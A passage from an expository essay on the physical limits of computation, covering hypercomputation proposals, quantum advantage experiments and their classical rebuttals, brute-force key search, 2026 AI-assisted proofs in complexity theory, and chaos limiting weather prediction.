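which is never more than e^(aτ/2). But according to quantum field theory, empty space feels warm to an accelerating observer, with a temperature of a/2π. This is the Unruh effect. An observer who can survive temperatures only up to T can therefore accelerate at no more than 2πT, and putting this value for a into e^(aτ/2) gives the limit.

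For example, suppose the observer accelerates at 1 g, the acceleration of gravity on Earth, for ten years. In the computer's frame, the observer shoots away at almost the speed of light, slows down, stops and comes back, like a ball thrown into the air. In natural units aτ is about 10.3, so α is about 17 and the computer can run for about 169 years. (The simpler limit e^(aτ/2) would allow a factor of 174, so it is quite loose here.) An observer who had to start and finish at rest beside the computer would gain a factor of only about 2.5.

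A computer that checks a billion rows a second can complete a truth table with 58 variables in ten years and one with 62 variables in 169 years. The ship needs an initial kinetic energy about 86 times the energy equivalent of its mass.

At 1 g, the Unruh effect warms the observer by only about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ degrees, too little to prevent this trip. For an observer who can survive room temperature, the limit would allow α to reach about e^(10¹⁴) in one second. That would take an acceleration of nearly 10²² g, so a real ship would break up long before the heat mattered. The limit therefore rules out an infinite speedup but allows enormous finite ones. A finite speedup is not enough to decide the halting problem, because no computable time limit is long enough for every program that halts.

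Borsten and Kim find that the speedup is also finite in the best-known Malament–Hogarth spacetimes. In anti-de Sitter space, a model universe with a negative cosmological constant, the computer can have an infinite future, but only at a temperature above zero, so a particle energetic enough to destroy it will almost certainly hit it eventually. A rotating black hole evaporates unless something keeps adding matter or energy to it. Surrounding the black hole with radiation at its own temperature would prevent it from evaporating, but that radiation would eventually destroy the computer.

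The black-hole result is less secure than the flat-space one because it relies on unproved conjectures about quantum gravity, including one that implies anyone crossing the inner horizon burns up. A single fall into a black hole can exceed the formula's rate, though the speedup is still finite. The formula holds there only as a long-run average, because the observer cannot survive to repeat the fall.

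Borsten and Kim also assume that the observer has a body. They set aside an observer made purely of information, who could travel as a light signal and experience no time. A digital AI system could in principle travel this way, but it would gain no more than by being switched off until the answer was ready, and the answer would still have to arrive after a finite time.

### A wave that adds up the halting programs

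The other kind of hypercomputer relies on exact real numbers. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the standard three-dimensional wave equation can turn a computable starting shape into an uncomputable result. A shape is computable if a program can calculate its height at any point to any accuracy.

Their method starts with a list of the programs that halt. A computer can produce this list by running all programs in turn, a few steps at a time, and adding each one when it stops. Let a(i) be the number of the i-th program on the list, and let

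s = 2^(−a(1)) + 2^(−a(2)) + 2^(−a(3)) + …

The k-th binary digit of s is 1 if program k halts and 0 if it doesn't, so s is uncomputable. A computer can keep adding a term for each program that halts, but while program 3 is still running, it has no general way to determine whether that program will halt later and change the third digit.

*On Measurement and Computation* (2011) notes that Pour-El and Richards built their starting wave from a number of this form. A simplified version uses a wave that is initially at rest and has the same height f(r) at every point at distance r from the centre. If the wave travels at speed 1, its height at the centre after time t is

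f(t) + t × f′(t),

where f′ is the slope of f. The slope matters because the wave converges on the centre from all directions.

The starting shape has a ripple at distance 1 for each program on the list. The i-th ripple has height zero and slope 2^(−a(i)) at that distance, but is so narrow that its height never exceeds 2^(−i). The starting shape is computable because the first n ripples give its height to within 2^(−n). But the slopes add up to s, so the height at the centre is s after one unit of time.

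The wave only adds up information that was already in its starting shape. Making that shape exactly would require adding a ripple for every program that ever halts, which means finishing an endless computation first. A real wave in air or water can't have ripples narrower than the spacing between atoms. If the shape contains only the first million ripples, the result is computable and covers only the first million programs found to halt.

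The result also depends on measuring the height at a single point. *Algorithmic Information Theoretic Issues in Quantum Mechanics* states a general theorem that explains why. A linear process of this kind keeps every computable state computable exactly when it is bounded, meaning that it never magnifies a disturbance by more than a fixed factor. The process is unbounded if we measure disturbances by their greatest height, because focusing can turn a very low ripple into a tall peak, but it is bounded if we measure them by their energy, which the wave conserves. The average height over any small ball in the example is therefore computable, and real instruments measure such averages.

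### Neural networks with infinitely precise weights

In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied neural networks that feed their outputs back in as inputs. These networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can if their weights are fractions, but if the weights can be any real numbers, they can also compute functions that no Turing machine can compute.

To decide the halting problem, for example, we could give the network a weight whose n-th binary digit is 1 if program n halts and 0 if it doesn't. The network can read the digits one at a time by repeatedly doubling the number. If the result is at least 1, the digit is 1 and the network subtracts 1 before doubling again. Otherwise the digit is 0. Starting with 0.625, which is 0.101 in binary, the network gets 1.25, then 0.5, then 1, so it reads 1, 0, 1.

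The weight encodes all the answers, so whoever sets it must already know them. Training on a digital computer can't find the weight, because training is itself a program. An analogue device might have the right weight by luck, but nobody could tell which device had it.

Noise would make the weight useless anyway, because each doubling also doubles any error. An error of one part in a million reaches the size of a whole digit after about 20 doublings, so the network can read only about 20 answers. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen later proved that with realistic noise such networks can compute no more than a machine with a finite number of states. Analogue AI chips, which store weights as physical quantities such as electrical conductance, therefore can't solve the halting problem.

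### Finite information and Gandy's theorem

Physics may rule out infinitely precise weights even without noise. Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on how much information fits into a finite region. If a system has diameter D and energy E, the number N of different states it can be in satisfies

ln N ≤ πED

in natural units. An object one metre across with a mass of one kilogram can hold at most about 10⁴³ bits. This is vastly more than any existing memory can hold, but it is finite, so a weight with infinitely many meaningful digits would not fit.

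The Bekenstein bound also limits how much memory the black-hole computer can have for a given size and energy. A computer with fixed memory is weaker than a Turing machine however long it runs, so the computer in orbit would have to keep growing.

Growth alone doesn't take a machine beyond Turing computability either, according to a theorem based on Robin Gandy's work. Arrighi and Dowek (2011), in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory*, prove it from five assumptions:

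- The laws of physics are the same everywhere.
- They are the same at all times.
- A finite region has only finitely many possible states.
- Information travels at a limited speed.
- At the start, everything outside some finite region is in a fixed "quiet" state, and quiet regions stay quiet unless something reaches them.

The proof divides space into equal cubes. Each cube has finitely many possible states, and its next state depends only on its current state and those of its neighbours. A finite table can therefore list every case, and the same table works for every cube at every step. Only finitely many cubes are active at once, so a Turing machine can update them one by one and calculate the state of the whole system after any number of steps.

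The theorem needs all five assumptions, because if any one were dropped, the physics could contain an infinite table of answers. If the laws could vary from place to place, the i-th cube could flip a bit exactly when program i halts. If a cube could have infinitely many states, a law could turn the number i directly into the answer for program i. The black-hole computer avoids the theorem in another way. The proof relies on counting steps on a clock shared by all of space, and a Malament–Hogarth spacetime has no shared clock that would allow everything later to be calculated from the state of space at one moment.

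Quantum theory contradicts the assumption of finitely many states. Even a qubit, the simplest quantum system, has a continuous range of states, although measuring it gives only one of two results. Michael Nielsen also pointed out that the basic rules of quantum theory don't forbid an operation that flips a bit exactly when program i halts.

Arrighi and Dowek therefore prove a quantum version with different assumptions. They require that measuring a finite region can give only finitely many results, and they adapt the speed limit to allow for entanglement. They also restrict amplitudes, the numbers that describe quantum states, to those that can be built from fractions and a few fixed numbers such as √2. Otherwise the digits of an amplitude could contain the answers to the halting problem, as the digits of an infinitely precise weight could. Because the theorem assumes this restriction, it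 doesn't show that amplitudes in nature obey it.

### Why random bits don't help

A truly random source, such as radioactive material, almost certainly produces an uncomputable sequence of bits if it runs forever. This makes random bits useful for choosing passwords, since an attacker who knows all the code still can't predict them.

But an uncomputable sequence need not contain the answer to any particular question. If we use random bits to guess whether programs 1, 2, 3 and so on halt, the chance that the first 20 guesses are all right is about one in a million, and we can't tell when they are. Cleverer uses of the bits don't help either, because if a program with random bits computes a function correctly more than half the time on every input, an ordinary program can compute that function too.

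A biased coin could help solve an uncomputable problem if the binary digits of its probability of heads contained the answers. A program could toss the coin many times, estimate the probability and read off the digits. The first 20 digits would take roughly 4²⁰ tosses, about a trillion. A qubit with a suitable amplitude would work the same way, since measuring it is like tossing a biased coin. But somebody would have to set the bias of the coin or qubit exactly, which again requires knowing the answers first.

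### No test could certify a hypercomputer

Suppose somebody produces a sealed box and claims it solves the halting problem. We can check an answer of "halts" by running the program until it stops, if we can wait that long. But running the program can't confirm an answer of "never halts". A proof sometimes can, but no proof system covers every case.

No finite set of observations can show that a box computes an uncomputable function, even if we could check every answer. We could ask only finitely many questions, and a finite table can hold the right answers to all of them. For example, 608 six-state Busy Beaver machines were still undecided at the end of October 2026. A box that correctly classified all of them would be extraordinary, but an ordinary computer could store a table of 608 bits that gives the same answers, and an AI system that was very good at finding proofs might also produce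 them.

Scientists accept many general claims on finite evidence, so they might still come to believe that the box was a hypercomputer, but they would need a well-tested physical theory of how it worked. This would be especially difficult for the black-hole computer. Wüthrich points out that nothing marks the inner horizon for someone crossing it, and cites a proof by John Manchak that, under mild assumptions, no observations can determine the overall shape of spacetime. A programmer who had heard nothing would not know whether the deadline had passed. The silence could also mean that the computer had broken down or the signal had been lost.

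## Quantum computers, code-breaking and the feasibility version

Quantum computers, unlike hypercomputers, already exist. They can compute only what a Turing machine can, but for a few important problems they seem to need far fewer steps. Under the feasibility version of the thesis, no reasonable computer can have more than a polynomial advantage over an ordinary one. That version is false if the quantum advantage is real and engineers can build large, reliable quantum computers.

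### Qubits and interference

A qubit's state consists of two amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1, each with a probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so two ways of reaching the same result can cancel out, which physicists call interference.

For example, an operation called the Hadamard gate gives a qubit in state 0 an amplitude of 1/√2 for both 0 and 1, so measuring it then is like tossing a fair coin. The gate gives a qubit in state 1 an amplitude of 1/√2 for 0 and −1/√2 for 1. If we start with 0 and apply the gate twice without measuring in between, the two routes to 1 have amplitudes 1/2 and −1/2 and cancel, while the two routes to 0 each have amplitude 1/2 and add up to 1. The result is certain to be 0, whereas a coin tossed a second time is still random.

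A group of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each string of n bits. A gate can change all of them in one operation, but a measurement yields only one string. Measuring a quantum computer right after it had tried every answer at once would give a random answer, so that common description in popular accounts is misleading. A quantum algorithm is useful only if it makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel.

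An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one by storing its amplitudes in a table and updating them after each gate, as long as a program can calculate each gate's effect. The table gives the probability of each result, and a random number generator can pick one using those probabilities. A quantum computer therefore cannot solve the halting problem or compute any other uncomputable function.

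But this simulation is exponentially slower, because each extra qubit doubles the table. At 8 bytes per amplitude, 40 qubits need about 9 terabytes of memory and 65 qubits need about 300 million terabytes. *Constructive interference at the edge of quantum ergodic dynamics* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2025) reports that simulating each of its 40-qubit circuits exactly took three hours on a machine with 11.5 terabytes of memory.

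### Shor's factoring algorithm

The best-known threat to the feasibility version is Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm for factoring whole numbers. It factors a number N as follows.

1. Choose a number a that has no factor in common with N. The remainders of a, a², a³ and so on after division by N eventually repeat with some period r.
2. Find r.
3. If r is even, calculate a^(r/2). The numbers just below and just above it usually each share a factor with N, which an ordinary computer can find quickly. If this fails, start again with another a.

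If N is 15 and a is 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so r is 4. Half of r is 2, and 7² is 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5.

Only the second step needs a quantum computer. When N has hundreds of digits, the period is usually far too long to find by listing remainders. The quantum computer gives a nonzero amplitude to every exponent in a large range, computes all the corresponding remainders, and applies the quantum Fourier transform. The amplitudes of results that don't fit the period almost cancel, so a few measurements are enough to find r. The number of steps grows roughly as the cube of the number of digits.

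Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages*, compare this with the best classical method, the general number field sieve. Its running time grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

which is faster than any polynomial in the number of digits. The largest number of the relevant kind that anyone has publicly factored with it has 250 digits, or 829 bits, and took about 2,700 years of processor time. According to the formula, a 2,048-bit number, a common size in the RSA encryption system, would take about 200 billion times as much work.

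So if large quantum computers are possible and factoring is hard for ordinary computers, the feasibility version is false. But nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Such a proof would also show that P differs from NP, because an ordinary computer can quickly check a proposed factor, and if P equaled NP, it could quickly find one too.

The main evidence is that mathematicians have looked for a fast classical factoring method for decades and haven't found one. This evidence is a little weaker now that AI systems also look for such methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. But a fast classical factoring method would not be enough to uphold the feasibility version, because quantum computers also appear to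 have an exponential advantage in simulating quantum matter.

### Experiments with noisy machines

No quantum computer can yet factor numbers of the size used in encryption. In Google's processor, a typical two-qubit gate goes wrong 0.15% of the time, so a circuit with 2,000 of these gates avoids such errors in about 5% of runs. Factoring a 2,048-bit number would take billions of gates, so it requires error correction, which spreads the information in each qubit over many physical qubits. Threshold theorems from 1996 show that error correction can support computations of any length if errors are rare enough and nearly independent.

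In the meantime, physicists test tasks that noisy machines can perform and that seem hard for ordinary computers. One is random circuit sampling. The quantum computer applies randomly chosen gates, measures every qubit, and repeats this to collect many bit strings. Interference makes some strings more likely than others. To score the machine, experimenters calculate the ideal probability of each string it produced and compute

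2ⁿ × (average probability) − 1.

A perfect machine scores about 1, and one that produces only noise scores about 0.

In 2019 a 53-qubit Google processor took 200 seconds to produce samples that, by the best estimate at the time, would have taken a classical computer 10,000 years. *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers soon lowered the estimate to two and a half days on a supercomputer, and that a classical method eventually produced better samples in less time than the experiment.

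Google later ran much larger circuits on a 103-qubit processor called Willow. With 40 cycles of gates it reached a fidelity of 0.001, so roughly one sample in a thousand came from the right distribution and the rest were noise. Google estimated that simulating this with known methods would take the Frontier supercomputer about 10²⁵ years. In *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*, Aaronson considers Quantinuum's experiments even more convincing, because their gates were accurate enough to give a score of order 1 with about 100 qubits.

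Scoring the samples requires the ideal probabilities, which nobody can calculate for circuits this hard, so experimenters have to extrapolate from circuits they can still simulate.

Google's Quantum Echoes experiment avoids part of this problem by measuring a number that a second quantum computer could check. It runs a random circuit forwards, disturbs a distant qubit, runs the circuit backwards, and measures another qubit. If the disturbance doesn't affect the measured qubit, the backward run returns it to its starting state. Otherwise this return, called the echo, is imperfect. Physicists call the strength of the echo an out-of-time-order correlator, or OTOC. The main experiment runs the forward-and-backward sequence twice, which lets more paths interfere.

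With 40 qubits, Google could compare the results with exact simulations. It measured accuracy with a signal-to-noise ratio, which is about 0.7 for unrelated numbers. For the single echo, the quantum computer scored 5.4 and a classical approximation scored 5.3. For the part of the double echo that comes from the extra interference, the quantum computer scored 3.9 and the classical approximation only 1.1.

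The team then measured 65-qubit circuits in 2.1 hours each and estimated that Frontier would need 3.2 years per circuit, about 13,000 times as long. The team projected the accuracy of these measurements from those on smaller circuits.

In April 2026, *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* ruled out another classical method. However, *An efficient classical algorithm for OTOCs in chaotic quantum dynamics* (Liu, Quek and colleagues, 2026) has since presented a polynomial-time method for qubits in a line. The method follows the boundaries between regions where the calculation is simple. In a line, each boundary is a point with few possible positions, but on a flat grid like Google's it is a curve that can take a huge number of shapes. Whether a fast method exists for the grid is still an open problem.

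### IBM's self-checking circuits

Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, designed a sampling experiment whose accuracy can be verified. The team, from IBM, the University of Chicago and other institutions, starts with a circuit made of Clifford gates, which an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently. This lets them measure how accurately the quantum computer runs the circuit. They then add T gates, small rotations that make simulation much harder.

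Extra check qubits detect errors, and the team keeps only the runs with no detected errors, about 4 in 10,000. The team adds T gates only where they cannot affect the checks. On IBM's hardware, these gates are changes in the timing of later signals, so they add no noise of their own. The version without T gates had a fidelity of 0.38. The team calculated that adding them could lower this by only about 0.01 and, after allowing for statistical uncertainty, certified a fidelity of at least 0.349.

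IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* announced the first version on 30 July 2026. The table shows what had happened to this circuit and related ones by November.

| IBM circuit | Quantum result | Classical result |
|---|---|---|
| 70 qubits in a line, no T gates | 1,726 samples in 33 minutes, fidelity about 0.37 | 1,726 samples from the ideal distribution in 21 minutes on 8 graphics processors |
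| 70 qubits in a line, 468 T gates (the July announcement) | 2,051 samples in 16 minutes, fidelity at least 0.284 | Exact probabilities of all 2,051 samples in 37 minutes on 256 graphics processors |
| 64 qubits in a ring, 314 T gates | 1,389 samples in 14.5 minutes, fidelity at least 0.349 | 1,389 samples in 14.4 minutes on 8 graphics processors, fidelity at least 0.908 |
| 64 qubits in a ring, more T gates early on | Fidelity at least 0.162 | Beyond the method that simulated the previous ring |

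Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026), in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, simulated the July circuit by working along the line of qubits instead of forwards in time. Each pair of neighbours interacts in only 35 of the 70 layers of gates, so the largest table had 2³⁵ entries instead of 2⁷⁰. Adding T gates makes no difference to this method. Martiel and colleagues therefore joined the ends of the line to make a ring, which prevents this shortcut.

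Qiu and colleagues found a different weakness in the ring. A check's influence spreads to more qubits when traced backwards through the circuit, so the early layers have almost no room for a T gate that doesn't disturb a check. Of the 314 T gates, 278 were in the last ten of the 73 layers and only one was in the first 50. T gates near the end make a circuit only a little harder to simulate. The checks that made the experiment verifiable had therefore also made it easier to simulate, although Qiu and colleagues show that this doesn't always happen. IBM's team responded within a week with the circuit in the last row, which has 35 T gates in its first half.

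### The Hagar–Aaronson dispute

Two weeks before IBM's announcement, the philosopher of science Amit Hagar argued in *The NISQ Trap* (2026) that such defeats are to be expected. NISQ ("noisy intermediate-scale quantum") machines lack full error correction. Noise gradually erases the effects of early gates, so the results depend mainly on the last few layers. The machines therefore work well only on circuits that are shallow or have strong mathematical structure, and classical algorithms also handle those circuits well.

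According to Hagar, all but one of the main demonstrations since 2018 have been called into question within 18 months. Classical computers reproduced some, others had exploitable structure, and general theorems about noisy circuits apply to the rest. His exception is Quantum Echoes, though he notes that Google checked its accuracy only up to 40 qubits.

Aaronson replied that sampling experiments began to clearly beat any existing classical computer about two years ago, barring a much better algorithm. He objected that the algorithm Hagar cites against Google's sampling takes time exponential in the circuit's depth. Hagar answered in the comments that the main theorem of the paper he cites removes this dependence if correlations in the noisy circuit decay quickly enough. But that theorem describes how running time grows for very large circuits, and Hagar accepts that nobody has reproduced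 Google's samples.

Aaronson and Hagar agree that the real goal is an error-corrected quantum computer and that nothing yet rules one out, but they disagree about what to expect in the meantime. Aaronson thinks quantum mechanics predicts an exponential advantage so strongly that anyone who defends the feasibility version has to explain what would prevent it. Hagar replies that quantum mechanics doesn't guarantee the well-behaved noise that the threshold theorems assume, so experimenters need to test for it.

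IBM's experience since then supports Hagar's warning about estimates of how much classical computing a task needs. The experimenters had estimated that sampling the circuit without T gates would take a classical computer up to 10²⁵ seconds, but Qiu and colleagues then did it in 21 minutes. Classical computers still haven't matched some demonstrations, so the pattern Hagar described may not continue.

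None of these experiments could refute the feasibility version on its own, because that version concerns how running times grow as problems get larger. Aaronson accepts that noisy machines eventually become easy to simulate as circuits grow, so a lasting exponential advantage depends on error correction.

### What quantum hardware would add to AI

An AI system with access to a large, error-corrected quantum computer could use it for particular calculations, much as language models now use code tools. It could break RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, and simulate some molecules and materials far more accurately. The advantage in simulation depends on the case. Kammerlander and colleagues write that researchers still need to identify suitable hard examples of some problems, including finding the lowest energy of a quantum system.

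The gains for machine learning are less clear. Some quantum algorithms solve systems of linear equations exponentially faster than classical ones, but only if the data has a structure that allows fast loading. Loading a large, arbitrary dataset takes time proportional to its size, which can cancel the speedup.

Quantum computers offer a square-root speedup for unstructured search, where the only way to find the right item is to test candidates. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm starts with equal amplitudes for all N candidates. Each step reverses the sign of the right candidate's amplitude and then reflects every amplitude about the average. With four candidates, the amplitudes start at 1/2, and the sign reversal changes the right one to −1/2. The average is now 1/4, so the reflection turns the three wrong amplitudes into 0 and the right one into 1, completing the search in one step. In general,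 the algorithm takes about 0.8 × √N steps, and no quantum algorithm can do substantially better.

With a square-root speedup, a quantum computer could search a trillion candidates in about 800,000 steps. But if each error-corrected quantum step took a million times as long as a classical test, the speedup would almost disappear. Kammerlander and colleagues leave square-root speedups out of their compendium because early error-corrected machines are unlikely to overcome such overheads.

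### Trying every 256-bit key

Physics also limits brute-force search. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Erasure turns two possible states into one, so the surroundings must become more disordered to compensate. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, far less than real chips use.

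A 256-bit encryption key has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible values. A computer that erased just one bit for each key it tried would need about 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules to try them all, which is about 3 trillion times the energy the Sun will give off in its 10-billion-year lifetime. Like the Bekenstein bound on memory, this limit comes from physics, not the Church–Turing thesis, since finding a key is a computable problem.

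Landauer's limit doesn't apply to a reversible computer, which never erases information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be made reversible. The computer saves the steps it takes, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to clear its memory. But this doesn't make the search feasible, because a billion reversible computers each trying a billion keys a second would still take about 4 × 10⁵¹ years.

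Quantum gates are reversible too, so Landauer's limit doesn't apply to them directly, though error correction does erase bits. Grover's algorithm would need about 3 × 10³⁸ steps to find the key. The steps have to happen one after another, so at a billion a second they would take about 10²² years. Dividing the keys among a trillion quantum computers would make the search only a million times faster, reducing it to about 10¹⁶ years, because each machine's search time is proportional to the square root of the number of keys it searches.

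### Secrets with structure

These figures assume that an attacker can do no better than guess. That seems to be true of a randomly chosen key for AES-256, a widely used cipher. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a new attack on AES, but only on weakened versions with fewer rounds of scrambling. A 256-bit elliptic-curve key is just as long but easier to break, because it has a mathematical structure that attacks can exploit. The best classical attack takes only about 2¹²⁸ steps, and Shor's method could break the key in polynomial time.

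A secret can also have structure because of how somebody produced it. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves that now protect much of the web. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda explains that their parameters came from unexplained "seed" numbers supplied by the National Security Agency (NSA). Some people suspected that the NSA had chosen the seeds to create a secret weakness. In *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, Schneier reported a rumour that the seeds were hashes, or scrambled versions, of English sentences. He also reported a $12,000 prize for finding the original sentences.

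The scrambling method produces 160-bit numbers, so finding any input that gives a particular seed would take about 10⁴⁸ guesses. People instead tried likely sentences, without success. Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) that an internal Claude model had worked out the answer in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. A clock that counts whole seconds has only about 32 million possible values in a year, which a laptop can test quickly once somebody has the right generator.

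Valsorda reproduced the result. The result doesn't break the curves, and it makes a deliberate weakness much less likely. It also shows that the energy needed for brute force limits what an AI system can discover only if the secret has no pattern the system can find, which usually nobody can prove.

### What the 2026 proofs add about hardness

AI systems proved two long-standing conjectures about hard problems in late 2026. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes the first, OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. A unique game is a list of constraints on pairs of variables, where each variable's value determines the other's. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find, because guessing one variable's value fixes the values of all variables linked to it.

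This trick fails if a few constraints have to be broken. By the theorem, when the variables have enough possible values, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some assignment satisfies 99% of the constraints from games in which no assignment satisfies more than 1%. This means that a polynomial-time method for telling them apart would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP.

The theorem has consequences for many practical problems. For example, suppose we want to divide a network into two parts so that as many links as possible run between them. A fast algorithm from the 1990s always achieves at least about 87.8% of the best possible number. Researchers have now proved that guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard. If P and NP differ, no AI system can find a polynomial-time algorithm with a better guarantee. Quantum computers probably can't provide one either, since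 researchers don't expect them to solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time.

The second result, VP ≠ VNP, doesn't depend on an unproved assumption. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on 23 November. The result concerns the permanent of a matrix, which is like the determinant but without minus signs. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the determinant of a large matrix, but not the permanent.

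VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP but doesn't imply it. The proofs cover only methods that add and multiply, while an ordinary program can also examine a number's digits and choose its next step accordingly. P versus NP was still open at the start of December 2026. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that factoring is hard, because factoring is probably not one of the hardest problems in NP.

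NP-hardness, like membership of P, depends on a problem's hardest inputs, so typical inputs may still be easy. Tools for verifying neural networks often succeed even though the general problem is NP-complete. Similarly, an AI system that plans deliveries or designs chips may never meet the hardest cases, or may do well enough with an answer that has no guarantee.

Encryption needs a problem that is hard almost every time somebody generates a key. Factoring a randomly chosen number is often easy, since half of all whole numbers are even and many others have small factors. RSA therefore uses products of two large primes, which no known classical method can factor quickly. A proof that P differs from NP would not show that any code is secure, because the hard cases might be too rare or too difficult to generate for use in a code.

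## Weather forecasts and chaos

Finding a random encryption key takes more computation than anyone could ever do, whereas long-range weather forecasting is limited by how precisely forecasters can measure the present state of the atmosphere. Even with unlimited computing power, small measurement errors would grow until the forecast was no better than the long-run average for the time of year. The time this takes is called the prediction horizon. Meteorologists have long put it at about two weeks for day-to-day weather, but a recent experiment with an AI model has reopened the question.

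### How errors grow in a chaotic system

In a chaotic system, two starting states that are almost identical lead to very different results later. This is known as sensitive dependence on initial conditions. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz demonstrated it in 1963, in *Deterministic nonperiodic flow*, with a model of only three equations. The gap between two nearby paths grows exponentially on average, so an initial error δ becomes about δ × e^(λt) after time t. The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, which is positive in a chaotic system. If Δ is the largest error we can tolerate, the forecast stays useful until about

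t ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ).

For example, if errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by about 20 days, because it allows about ten more doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Another 20 days would require another factor of a thousand, and an extra year would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more accurate.

None of this makes the system uncomputable. The doubling method for reading a neural network's infinitely precise weight is a simple chaotic system. Each step doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole part, so the first binary digit after 50 steps is the 51st binary digit of the starting number. A program can compute that digit from the first 51 digits of the starting number but can only guess it from the first 50. Forecasts of other chaotic systems also use up about one binary digit of the starting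 state in the time a small error takes to double. *The Lorenz Attractor and the Limits of Prediction* gives the loss for Lorenz's three equations as about 1.3 binary digits per unit of time.

A computer can carry as many digits as the calculation needs, and that number grows only in proportion to the length of the forecast. Given the exact starting state, an ordinary program could calculate the state at any later time to any accuracy, even in systems where no program can determine what eventually happens. Forecasts are limited by how precisely the starting state can be measured. A chaotic system can therefore satisfy the bold version of the Church–Turing thesis and still be unpredictable in practice, and a hypercomputer with the same measurements would face the same limit.

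### Why better measurements may stop helping

The horizon formula assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate, but in the atmosphere small features change much faster than large ones. In *Predictability*, Lorenz (1972) estimated that errors in large weather patterns double in about three days. If those were the only errors, each halving would extend the forecast by about three days. But errors in the positions of individual clouds double within hours, and after a day or so they cause errors in the larger patterns too. Halving these small-scale errors would therefore extend the forecast by only hours or less.

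Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, gives a worked example based on a 1969 paper by Lorenz. Weather models divide the atmosphere into gridboxes and treat the air inside each one as uniform. Suppose a model with 10-kilometre boxes gives good forecasts for seven days, and each halving of the box size adds smaller features whose errors double in half the time. Each halving then extends the forecast by only half as much as the one before.

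| Halvings | Box size | Forecast range if each halving added seven days | Forecast range if each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 km | 7 days | 7 days |
| 1 | 5 km | 14 days | 10.5 days |
| 2 | 2.5 km | 21 days | 12.25 days |
| 3 | 1.25 km | 28 days | 13.1 days |
| 10 | 10 m | 77 days | 13.99 days |
| No limit | 0 | No limit | 14 days |

The tenth halving adds only about ten minutes, although by then the model needs about a million times as many columns of boxes as at the start. If each gain is a fixed fraction of the previous one, the total is finite, whatever the fraction.

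The 1969 claim is stronger than sensitive dependence. In the 1963 model, forecasters can predict as far ahead as they like if they make the initial error small enough, but in the 1969 model they can't get past two weeks unless the initial error is exactly zero. Palmer calls this fixed limit the "real butterfly effect".

If the series of ever-smaller scales went on forever, an arbitrarily small error could change the weather in two weeks. No program could then compute that weather from measurements of the starting state, because a program can read only finitely many digits before it answers. But air's viscosity smooths out eddies smaller than about a millimetre. Below that size the doubling times stop shrinking, and each halving of the error again extends the forecast by a fixed amount, though only by a fraction of a second, which is too little for forecasters to notice.

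Palmer wrote that nobody knew whether the standard equations of fluid flow, the Navier–Stokes equations, strictly have this finite horizon. AI has since solved a related prize problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a flow obeying the equations can develop a singularity, a breakdown of its smooth motion, in finite time. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the fluid in the proof starts at rest and a smooth force drives it. The existence of such a flow doesn't settle how quickly small errors spread through ordinary weather.

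The two-week figure is also less firmly established than its fame suggests. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 study that extrapolated from an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. They also cite newer simulations in which errors level off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Physics World reports a much higher estimate of about 129 days. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that errors in large patterns, rather than at the smallest scales, may often limit regional forecasts. All these estimates depend on models, because nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with slightly different starting conditions.

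### What AI weather models have achieved

Conventional weather models solve physical equations. Most AI weather models instead learn from about 40 years of reconstructed global weather. Given the state of the atmosphere at one time, the model predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later, then uses that prediction as its next input.

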